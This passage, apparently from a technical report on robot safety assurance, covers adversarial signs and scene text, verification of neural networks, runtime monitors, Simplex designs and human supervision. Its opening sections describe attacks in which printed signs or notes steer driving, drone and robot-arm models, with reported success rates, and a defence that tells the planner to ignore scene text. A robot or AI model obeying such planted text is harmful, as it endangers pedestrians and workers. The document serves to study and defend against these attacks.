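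Attackers can succeed more often by optimising a sign's appearance as well as its words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that a driving model ignored a sign telling it to proceed while pedestrians were crossing, but obeyed the same word in different colours. In simulation, their signs succeeded in up to 82% of driving tests, 73% of drone landings and 96% of drone object-tracking tests. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%.

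Some other studies insert the text directly into the model's input instead of photographing it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) does this, and calls its success rates upper bounds because a real robot would sometimes misread the text.

Simple defences worked well in the sorting test. Telling the planner to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%, and having it check its plan in a separate step cut them by 85% to 100%. Covering all text before the image reached the planner stopped every attack, but a warehouse robot may need to read shelf labels.

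A robot may also need to read warnings. In one demonstration in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm ignored a handwritten note saying that the paint on a toy was still wet. In another, the words "stop look around" in a nearby artwork made the arm refuse a legitimate task. The robot therefore needs to judge which text is relevant, and it can get this wrong even without an attacker, as it did with the artwork.

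### Why average failure rates do not apply

Suppose the robot runs for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. This is good evidence about how often it will fail by accident, even if a certain pattern reliably hides a person from it, as long as people would almost never produce that pattern by chance. But an attacker who finds the pattern decides how often the robot encounters it, so the earlier hours of operation put no limit on the failure rate.

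The failures may also happen together, because a pattern that works on one robot can work on every robot with the same network.

Security analysts therefore ask how difficult an attack would be, and what harm it could do. For cars, the safety standard ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether they can still control the situation. The security standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates a threat by its impact and feasibility. Pavlitska and colleagues propose doing both analyses together, starting from one description of the system:

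| Step | Safety analysis | Security analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the problem | A malfunction that could cause harm | An attack that could cause harm |
| Rate it | Severity, exposure, controllability | Impact, feasibility |
| Decide what to do | Safety goals and integrity levels | Security goals and risk treatment |

One threat in their analysis is a sticker that makes a car's network mistake another vehicle for empty road. They rate the impact as high because it could cause a crash, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the overall risk as high. They consider tampering with training data easier.

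Working together also helps the teams notice when a measure that reduces one risk increases another. Covering text protects the warehouse robot from false instructions but hides warnings. If the robot stops whenever its network is uncertain, it is less likely to hit someone, but anyone with a confusing poster can make it stop and block an aisle. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a car that brakes suddenly for a fake sign on a motorway could cause a collision.

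### How high should these attacks rank?

There is a good case for ranking printed patterns below ordinary errors. The robot encounters dim aisles and kneeling people every day, and the crash in Tempe involved no attacker. An attacker also has simpler options, such as removing a stop sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and affects human drivers too. A pattern on clothing mainly endangers the person wearing it, so an attacker would have to get the victim to wear it. The failed tests on commercial cars also support this ranking, at least for attacks that hide signs.

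Pavlitska and colleagues don't compare these attacks with simpler sabotage, so their ratings don't settle the question. Putting up a fake sign has some advantages over removing a real one. The fake sign can affect every car that passes, it may look like street art, and the attacker doesn't have to touch any road equipment.

For the warehouse robot, it seems reasonable to address ordinary missed detections before printed patterns, especially if the site controls who can enter. Tampered training data deserve higher priority because one altered dataset could affect every robot, which simple sabotage can't easily do. Text in the scene also deserves higher priority if the robot can read, because writing a note takes no technical skill.

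## What can be proved about a neural network

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A search that finds no harmful inputs doesn't show that none exist. For a stop function that engineers can neither interpret nor test for long enough, such a proof would be very strong evidence, but its value depends on which properties and sets of inputs people can write down.

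### Stating the problem

A verification problem consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The tool has to show that:

for every input x in the set, the output f(x) meets the condition

For the warehouse robot, the set might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a kneeling worker by at most one brightness level in any colour value. The condition would be that the score for "person" stays above the score for "no person". Nobody could check these images one at a time, because with three choices for each of 921,600 values, there are 3^921,600 of them.

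The tool can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in the set that breaks the condition) or "unknown". Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always settles the question. A sound method is useful in a safety case even if it sometimes returns "unknown", but an unsound method isn't, because its proofs may be false.

### A proof by hand

The simplest method is interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

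h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. We want to prove that y always exceeds 0.7.

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both ends are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and h₁ has the same range.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and so does h₂.
- y therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

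The lower limit is 0.6, so the method can't prove the property even though it is true. Both neurons are active, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. To get 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other at the same time. The method allows this because intervals don't record how the two neurons are related.

One remedy is to use tighter bounds that keep those relations. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, describe a widely used method, DeepPoly, which bounds each neuron by a weighted sum of earlier neurons and then substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. Here that gives y = 2x₂ and a lower limit of 0.8, which proves the property. These bounds take much more computation than intervals.

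The other remedy is case-splitting, which applies a fast method to smaller sets. Cutting the range of x₁ in half raises the lower limit to exactly 0.7 in each half, which narrowly fails. Cutting it into thirds raises the limit to about 0.73 and completes the proof. Cutting the range of x₂ in half would not have helped, because the lower half still gives 0.6. A good tool therefore needs a good rule for choosing what to split.

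### Why the cost grows

Both neurons in the example were always active, which made the weighted sums exact. Now let x₂ range from 0.4 to 1.2, so that x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.3 to 0.7. The first neuron can be active or inactive, and no single straight line describes it. The tool can instead use a line that is never below the true value. For an input z that runs from l (negative) to u (positive), that line is:

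ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This gives h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − x₂) + 0.21, and therefore y ≥ 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21, which is at least 0.74. The true minimum is still 0.8. The bound can prove that y exceeds 0.7, but not that it exceeds 0.75.

Splitting on the neuron proves that y stays above 0.75. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.3.

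With n such neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every problem.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Guy Katz and colleagues gave that proof in the paper that introduced Reluplex, one of the first tools to verify networks of practical interest. Reluplex treats a network as a system of linear equations plus the ReLU rules. It first solves the linear part without requiring every neuron to satisfy its ReLU rule, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

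The test case was a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. This version used 45 small networks to choose turns. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One required property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The same 186 problems are now part of an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Much of their success depended on case-splitting, since a deliberately simple entry that used tight bounds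 without splitting proved only 54 of the 139.

ACAS Xu suits formal verification unusually well. Its inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a region of possible encounters by giving a range for each quantity. A proof covers every encounter in that region, whereas the generalisation bounds described earlier could limit only such a network's average error.

### What the best tools can handle

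Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case-splitting and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, and the judges recorded no wrong answers from it.

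The 94% partly reflects which problems people submitted. Some proposers left out the easiest ones, while others shrank their networks so that the tools might be able to analyse them. The largest network has 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow only one pixel of an image to change. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as current language models, have at most 76,000 weights and recognise only about 60% of ordinary test images. By comparison, OpenVLA, one of the robot models discussed earlier, has about 7 billion weights.

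Networks trained to be easy to verify give a better idea of the trade-offs that proofs currently require. The table shows some of the best, each tested on 10,000 images. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 categories.

| Images and limit on each colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
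| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

With the 8/255 limit, the provable network does far worse than the best adversarially trained one, which gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.3% under attack. Faster verification tools would hardly help, because only 1.3% of the images remain undecided. Most of the loss comes from training the network to be provable. A warehouse robot would be useless if its detector got 43% of ordinary images wrong, even if the detector's robustness were proved.

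### Networks with limited sensitivity

Developers can avoid a separate proof for each image by limiting how sensitive the network is to changes in its input. A network is Lipschitz-bounded if its scores never change by more than a known constant, L, times the change in the input. Developers can achieve L = 1 by restricting the weights so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. ReLU can't enlarge that difference either, so the bound holds for the whole network.

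The guarantee for an image then follows from the gap between the two highest scores:

guaranteed distance = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, which run from 0 to 1. If "person" scores 0.9, "no person" scores 0.2 and L is 1, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5, so no smaller change can alter the answer.

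The distance covered by the guarantee is enough to let one colour value move by almost half its range. But if all 921,600 values in the image get brighter by one level out of 255, the distance is 960/255, or about 3.8, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a barely visible change in the lighting.

The main advantage is speed, because the same calculation produces both the answer and the guarantee, so the robot could check every image as it arrives. Researchers have also built Lipschitz-bounded networks with a billion weights. However, the attention layers in transformers have no such limit on their sensitivity, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of older designs.

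### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with any network, even one whose weights are secret. For each image, the robot makes many copies, adds random noise to each one, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority answer. A small change to the original image only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two answers get shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote, the guaranteed distance is:

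σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the result is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network, and it is only probabilistic, because the robot estimates the shares from a sample. Suppose the robot processes ten images a second, using 1,000 copies of each image and a confidence of 99.9%. It has to run the network 10,000 times a second, and it issues 36,000 guarantees an hour, of which up to 36 could be invalid on average. An invalid guarantee doesn't mean the answer is wrong, but that limit is far above one dangerous failure in a million hours.

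Both methods guarantee that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently outputs "no person" with someone in view, the guarantee means that it will also miss the person in every nearby image.

### Steering in conditions nobody drove

Recent work has tried to replace small pixel changes with conditions that a vehicle might meet. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) examines four small networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, that steer a simulated car directly from camera images. For each of two roads, the team trained one network in clear weather only and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun.

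At each of many positions along the road, the team recorded a clear image and one in, say, fog. They then defined every strength of fog in between as a blend:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s from 0 to 1

The set now varies with one number per position instead of thousands of pixels. The tool cut the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could move from its value on the clear image.

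To set a limit, the team worked out how far a constant steering error pushes the car sideways:

sideways drift = speed² × time² × steering error / (2 × wheelbase)

The car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side. At 20 miles an hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up that margin in 1.85 seconds. The property is that the average steering change along the road never exceeds 0.84 degrees, even if the fog has a different strength at every position. The team also had each network drive in the simulator with every condition at full strength.

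| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| City road, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| City road, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

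The proof agreed with the driving in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the team found patterns of fog and darkness that push the average about 20% over the limit, but only if their strength changes from one position to the next. Real fog rarely does that, so the proof covered a larger set of conditions than it needed to. The one successful proof on the city road passed narrowly, because the car used up its entire margin in low sun.

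Ghalan and colleagues also report failures between the test cases. On the city road, the network trained only in clear conditions performed worst at 41% of full fog and 60% of full low sun. At full strength, its average steering change was only 0.69 times the permitted value in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. They argue that these failures explain why the car left its lane, but the car was being driven at full strength, where the average was within the limit. A likelier explanation is that the average leaves something out, such as what happens once the car drifts away from the recorded positions. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

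The proof assumes that the network responds to a blend of two images as it would to partial fog. It also relies on the figure of 1.85 seconds, which the team fitted to the highway results. It bounds only how much the conditions change the steering, so a network that steers equally badly in all of them would pass.

### Proving a small part of a robot's network

Vision-language-action models are far too large for these tools. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore divide the robot's network in two, so that only the smaller part needs a proof. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, and passes on a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines these numbers with readings from safety sensors and chooses the movement.

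For an indoor robot, the sensor readings are 11 laser distances, and the possible movements are forward, left and right. The properties forbid certain movements when an obstacle is too close. They must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, even if it misinterprets the image.

The tool divides the possible inputs into boxes and looks for boxes in which the small network always obeys the rules. In three simulated settings, it certified between 79% and 99% of the inputs. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the ACAS Xu work because the tool relies on sampling. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. Measuring by volume also counts all inputs equally, but a robot in a narrow aisle may spend most of its time in a small part of that volume.

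Outside the certified region, a separate check replaces unsafe movements while the robot runs. With this check, the simulated robots had no violations in their test runs, compared with violations in up to 2.7% of runs without it. For the robot that used an existing vision-language-action model, the check lowered the success rate from 80% to 68%.

A physical robot completed 18 runs without a collision when the check was on, and collided in 28% of runs when the team switched it off. That is a large improvement, but 18 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. The result also depends on accurate sensors that can detect the obstacle.

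### No formula for a person

The laser rule works because "an obstacle within half a metre" can be defined in terms of the sensor's readings. There is no such definition of "a person" in pixels, so proofs about images usually start from a photograph that someone has labelled and show that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. These proofs don't cover other photographs that nobody has labelled.

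One reply is to choose requirements that don't need the definition. A robot that stops for every obstacle doesn't have to distinguish people from other obstacles. But Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements depend on meaning, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table. Requiring a warehouse robot to keep further away from people than from boxes also depends on meaning.

Another approach is to replace the missing formula with a second network. In one group of competition problems, a generator network turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a car at that distance. The tool must prove that the network being checked estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a given range of these numbers, or find a counterexample. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. The proofs cover only the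 pictures the generator can make, so developers still have to show by testing that these resemble what a real camera records.

### Small changes and the operational domain

Most proofs cover a tiny set of inputs compared with the conditions in which a robot works. In another group of competition problems, the camera moves by up to 10 micrometres. The warehouse robot travels 15 centimetres between images, 15,000 times as far.

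Simply enlarging the set of images doesn't work. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a limit on pixel changes loose enough to include a night-time image also includes images that no camera could produce. The network will fail on some of these, so the proof will fail too.

Describing a condition with one number, such as the strength of fog, avoids this problem, but the description has to be accurate. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images looked reasonably like the simulator's but affected the network far more strongly. The team also had to leave out rain, because its random streaks don't fit a blend of two images. A full operational domain would need many such numbers at once, including some for conditions nobody has thought of.

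Developers can combine proofs with statistics. They try to prove that the network is robust around each image in a test set, then use the share of successes to estimate how often it will be both correct and robust in use. The estimate accounts for small changes to the images, but it still depends on the test images matching the conditions in service.

### Proved arithmetic and deployed arithmetic

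Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 if the addition is done first, because the format can't represent 16,777,217, and 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that can vary with the hardware, and even from one run to the next.

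Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but behave differently when they detect the rounding or the order of operations on a particular computer. All the verification tools they tested approved such networks. Running a tool at higher precision doesn't help, because the tool still examines a different function from the one the product computes.

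These networks were sabotaged, but in an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very slightly and matters only when two of them are almost equal. Developers can allow for this by requiring a proof that holds with some margin. To justify the margin, they need a limit on the rounding error for every order of operations the hardware might use, which Szász and colleagues argue is much harder to compute. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of digits after the point, makes the error easier to limit. Repeating the checks on the final hardware, as Cima and colleagues recommend, can reveal differences but can't cover every input.

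The tools can also contain ordinary mistakes. Eight of the 13 entries in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a program that calculates Lipschitz guarantees. In one demonstration, the program certified 98% of a set of digit images, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded on an even larger share of the set. The competition's organisers want every tool to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them. This would catch errors in the tools, but it would not catch differences between the arithmetic used in the proof and the arithmetic used in the robot.

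## Monitors and fallback systems around the network

Engineers can accept that the network will sometimes fail and surround it with components that stop a failure from hurting anyone, rather than try to show through testing, inspection or proof that the network itself is good enough. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system while it runs and triggers a safe response when it detects signs of a problem. If engineers can assure the monitor and the response by conventional methods, the safety case depends much less on the network.

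### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to assure. It may be able to do nothing except stop the machine.
- A safety monitor decides, many times a second, which of the two controls the machine.

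The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose the warehouse robot takes 0.2 seconds to register an obstacle and apply its brakes, which then reduce its speed by 1.5 metres per second every second. At its normal speed of 1.5 metres per second, it needs:

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres

A monitor that triggers a stop only when a box is one metre away acts too late. A person walking towards the robot at the same speed covers another 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so in that case the monitor has to act at 2.85 metres.

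The monitor only checks whether the machine is about to leave the set of states from which the safe controller can recover, so it doesn't need to detect whether the network has made a mistake.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. In the first, a small network balances a rod upright by moving the arm it hangs from. The team approximated the recoverable states with a formula:

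xᵀPx < 1

Here x lists the two angles and their speeds, and P is a matrix that makes the region as large as possible. The result is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The safe controller takes over at 1 and hands back control only below 0.1, so that the two controllers don't alternate rapidly. When the network was in control and a push sent the rod towards instability, the safe controller took over and stabilised it.

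One bad command could still move the rod from inside the region to a position it cannot recover from before the next check. A rigorous monitor therefore predicts where the next command will lead. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited, their region was a cautious underestimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the safety case for a machine that can injure someone would need the prediction.

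Their second system is a wheeled rover with a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. As an obstacle gets closer, the safe controller limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it until a person confirms that it may continue. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another run, the team simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, and the limits kept the rover from hitting the walls.

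The rover's safe controller uses lidar instead of the camera because lidar measures distance more accurately and needs no learned component to interpret its readings. It runs in an isolated part of the computer, so an attacker who takes over the network's part can't change the monitor. These were demonstrations rather than reliability tests, and the team tuned the stopping distances by experiment.

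### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the network's command completely. A safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. The usual method defines a control barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. At each step, the filter chooses the command u that solves:

minimise ‖u − network's command‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α(h) is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with h. The machine may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, but the speed at which it is allowed to approach falls to zero at the boundary.

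Suppose the warehouse robot must stay half a metre from a stationary obstacle. Then h is the distance minus 0.5, and it falls at the robot's speed. If α(h) is simply h per second, the rule becomes:

speed ≤ distance − 0.5

At 3 metres, the limit is 2.5 metres per second, so the robot keeps its normal speed of 1.5. At 1.5 metres, the filter slows the robot to 1 metre per second, and at 0.6 metres to 0.1. In this example, the robot can always brake hard enough to stay within the limit, but with a larger α it might not be able to.

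In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter to the vision-language-action model π0.5 without retraining the model. They tested the filter on 1,600 simulated episodes in which obstacles stood near the target object or in the robot arm's way.

| Permitted movements | Episodes without a collision: model alone | With filter | Tasks completed: model alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
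| Gripper moves but doesn't rotate | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Gripper moves and rotates | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter helped the model finish more tasks partly because the arm no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. But on the longest tasks, with rotation allowed, completion fell from 54% to 46%. A likely reason is that the filter can push the arm into positions where the model behaves erratically because they were rare in its training data.

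Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, provided the filter has the obstacle's correct position and a shape that fully encloses it. In practice, both conditions depend on learned components. A vision-language model names the single most critical obstacle, a second network finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure it. The arm still collided in 31% of episodes with rotation. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to perception errors, though the filter also protects only the gripper, not the rest of the arm.

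### What a cautious backup costs

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, avoids learned perception in the safety layer. It uses a conventional lidar program that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

height ≥ k × distance + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The guarantee covers distant obstacles only if they are taller, so it also limits how fast a car can go and still stop in time. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an obstacle that the car would have passed safely.

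In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The car brakes fully only for obstacles in its own lane and eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane. They made the network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each simulated test ten times.

| Position of the obstacle | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
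|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's lane | Collided every time | Stopped every time | Stopped every time |
| In the next lane | Finished 10 of 10 routes | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

In a different simulator, the safety layer passed the obstacle's position back to the planning software, which could then steer around it. The car finished 29 of 39 routes.

The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Bansal and colleagues argue that using lane detection is acceptable because it doesn't depend on obstacle detection, and a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. But in their test, both outputs came from the same network and the same sensors, so one cause could make both wrong.

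Suppose a lane error causes a crash by itself 10% of the time, a missed obstacle always causes one unless the safety layer reacts, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. By Bansal and colleagues' formulas, when the lane and obstacle outputs are both wrong, the probability of a crash is 10% with Perception Simplex and 55% with Synergistic Simplex. They are right that neither design's guarantee covers this case, but the newer design handles it much worse.

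### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check for signs that the network's answer is unreliable. The simplest uses the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Others measure how far the network's internal values are from those that the training images produced. The robot slows or stops when the monitor's score crosses a threshold.

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines this measure, usually called FPR95. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses would score 95%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that three established methods let through 32%, 34% and 64% of unfamiliar images on average when the familiar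 images were small photographs from CIFAR-10.

Detection rates vary widely between kinds of unfamiliar image, which an average doesn't show. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) missed under 2% of one set of photographs but about 35% of a set of textures. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes "far" inputs, whose content is very different from the training data, from "near" ones, which belong to new but similar categories. Near inputs can be extremely hard to detect. In one task in *ICONIC-444* (2026), where the familiar images showed almonds, the method with the best average missed 93% of images of rye flakes. The paper concludes that reliable detection remains unsolved. Someone kneeling behind a carton is probably a near input for the warehouse robot, since most of the image looks like any other aisle.

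The same threshold rejects 5% of familiar images. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. If one needless stop per eight-hour shift is acceptable, and every alarm stops the robot, only one familiar image in 288,000 may trigger an alarm. Such a lenient threshold would let many more unfamiliar images through. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces needless stops, but the robot travels 15 centimetres while waiting for each extra image.

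For a safety function, it makes more sense to fix the share of dangerous cases the monitor must catch and then count the false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors for agents trained by trial and error, does this by setting the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies. Both kinds of study call their result a false-positive rate at 95%, but the figures aren't comparable.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch every failure, because the network may confidently miss a person in an image that resembles its training data. The detector may also flag images that the network handles well, such as those showing a new floor colour.

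Vision-language models might detect danger more directly, but the three tested in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) performed poorly. They had to label 34,912 recorded moments from moving robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. No model, in any configuration, labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments as unsafe. The best accuracy was 73%, while labelling every moment safe would have achieved 72%.

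That figure may make the models look worse than they would be in use, because an answer of "potentially unsafe" also counts as a warning. The models were also fairly small and had not been trained for this task. Still, for one of the robots, the researchers defined "unsafe" as a front laser reading below 35 centimetres, a rule that a conventional program could apply directly.

### How good the monitor has to be

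Suppose the warehouse robot's network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. The robot needs PL d, which permits at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the monitor may miss only one of the network's failures in 1,000:

1/1,000 per hour × 1/1,000 missed = 1/1,000,000 per hour

The monitor has to catch 99.9% of the failures. By the 3/T rule, it must catch every one of about 3,000 representative failures to show this with 95% confidence.

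If the developers wait for the failures to happen naturally, collecting 3,000 of them takes 3 million hours, exactly as long as testing the whole robot without considering the monitor separately. Adding a monitor makes the robot safer, but it doesn't by itself reduce the time needed to demonstrate the required safety.

The developers can save time by causing failures on purpose, for example with dummies in dim aisles or recorded images that the network got wrong. The 3,000 failures then have to resemble those that will happen in service, including ones nobody has thought of. If the dummies all stand in the open, the test provides no evidence about people behind cartons. Repeating one failure 3,000 times with small variations doesn't help either.

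The other way to save time is to choose a monitor whose performance can be predicted from its design. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid object at shin height works the same way whether the network missed a kneeling person or a standing one. The developers need to show that the scanner detects legs, clothing and boots, and that people can't be in danger without crossing its beam. They can test much of this without waiting for the network to fail.

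### Shared causes of failure

The multiplication above assumes that a network failure doesn't make a monitor failure more likely. The table shows what happens if some network failures have a cause that always makes the monitor fail too, while the monitor still catches 99.9% of the rest.

| Share of network failures with a common cause | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
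| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |

A common cause behind 1% of the failures raises the robot's dangerous failure rate to 11 times the PL d limit. Improving the monitor on the other 99% would barely lower that rate.

If the network and the monitor share a camera, dirt on the lens or glare from a doorway can affect both. If they share training data, both may lack examples of people kneeling. Gottschalk and colleagues found that two networks can fail on the same hard images even when their data and designs differ.

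A different kind of sensor removes some, but not all, common causes of failure. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network steers by the same lidar distances that the safety monitor uses. If the lidar beams pass through a glass door, neither the network nor the monitor detects the door. The designers can add a bumper switch or ultrasonic sensor for that case, but only if they anticipate it.

The hard part is showing that the remaining common causes are rare enough. To demonstrate that fewer than one network failure in 1,000 also defeats the monitor, the developers must again collect thousands of failures.

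### Where to place the trust

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that safety should depend as little as possible on learned components. Justified confidence in a critical component requires understanding its behaviour almost completely, which the paper considers infeasible for neural networks. Engineers should therefore treat the network as untrusted and guard it with simpler components that they understand. A later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), presents a choice between "Safe AI" and using AI safely, and recommends the second.

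The argument is strongest when the guard can be conventional. The rover's safe controller needs only distances, so engineers can examine its whole design. The network's quality affects how often the rover stops rather than whether it hits a wall.

A guard provides much weaker assurance when it has to recognise things, such as people among boxes. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that perception is difficult without AI, and they distinguish guards that engineers can fully assure from those they can't. When a guard can't be fully assured, safety depends on the network and the guard failing in different situations, which nobody can validate to the level required. They recommend making the network and guard as different as possible and adding further layers of defence. Both measures should reduce the risk, but they don't establish how often the network and guard would fail together.

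Designers can often avoid the problem by making the warehouse robot stop for every obstacle, but it will then also stop for a hanging strip of plastic wrap. Such caution can prevent a system from finishing most of its routes, as it did with Perception Simplex, which finished one in ten. Designers under commercial pressure will therefore tend to put learned perception back into the guard. For a slow robot in wide aisles, the simpler requirement seems well worth the extra stops.

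### Human supervisors

A person can recognise a dangerous situation that no sensor rule describes, so many designs rely on a human supervisor as the last fallback. But a supervisor has to notice the problem and act in time, and people are poor at watching for rare events. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), by Norman Mackworth, describes an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

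A supervisor of one warehouse robot would have a much duller task. If the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, a supervisor working eight-hour shifts would face one failure every 125 shifts. As the network improves, the supervisor gets less practice and it becomes more natural to look away, as the operator did in Tempe.

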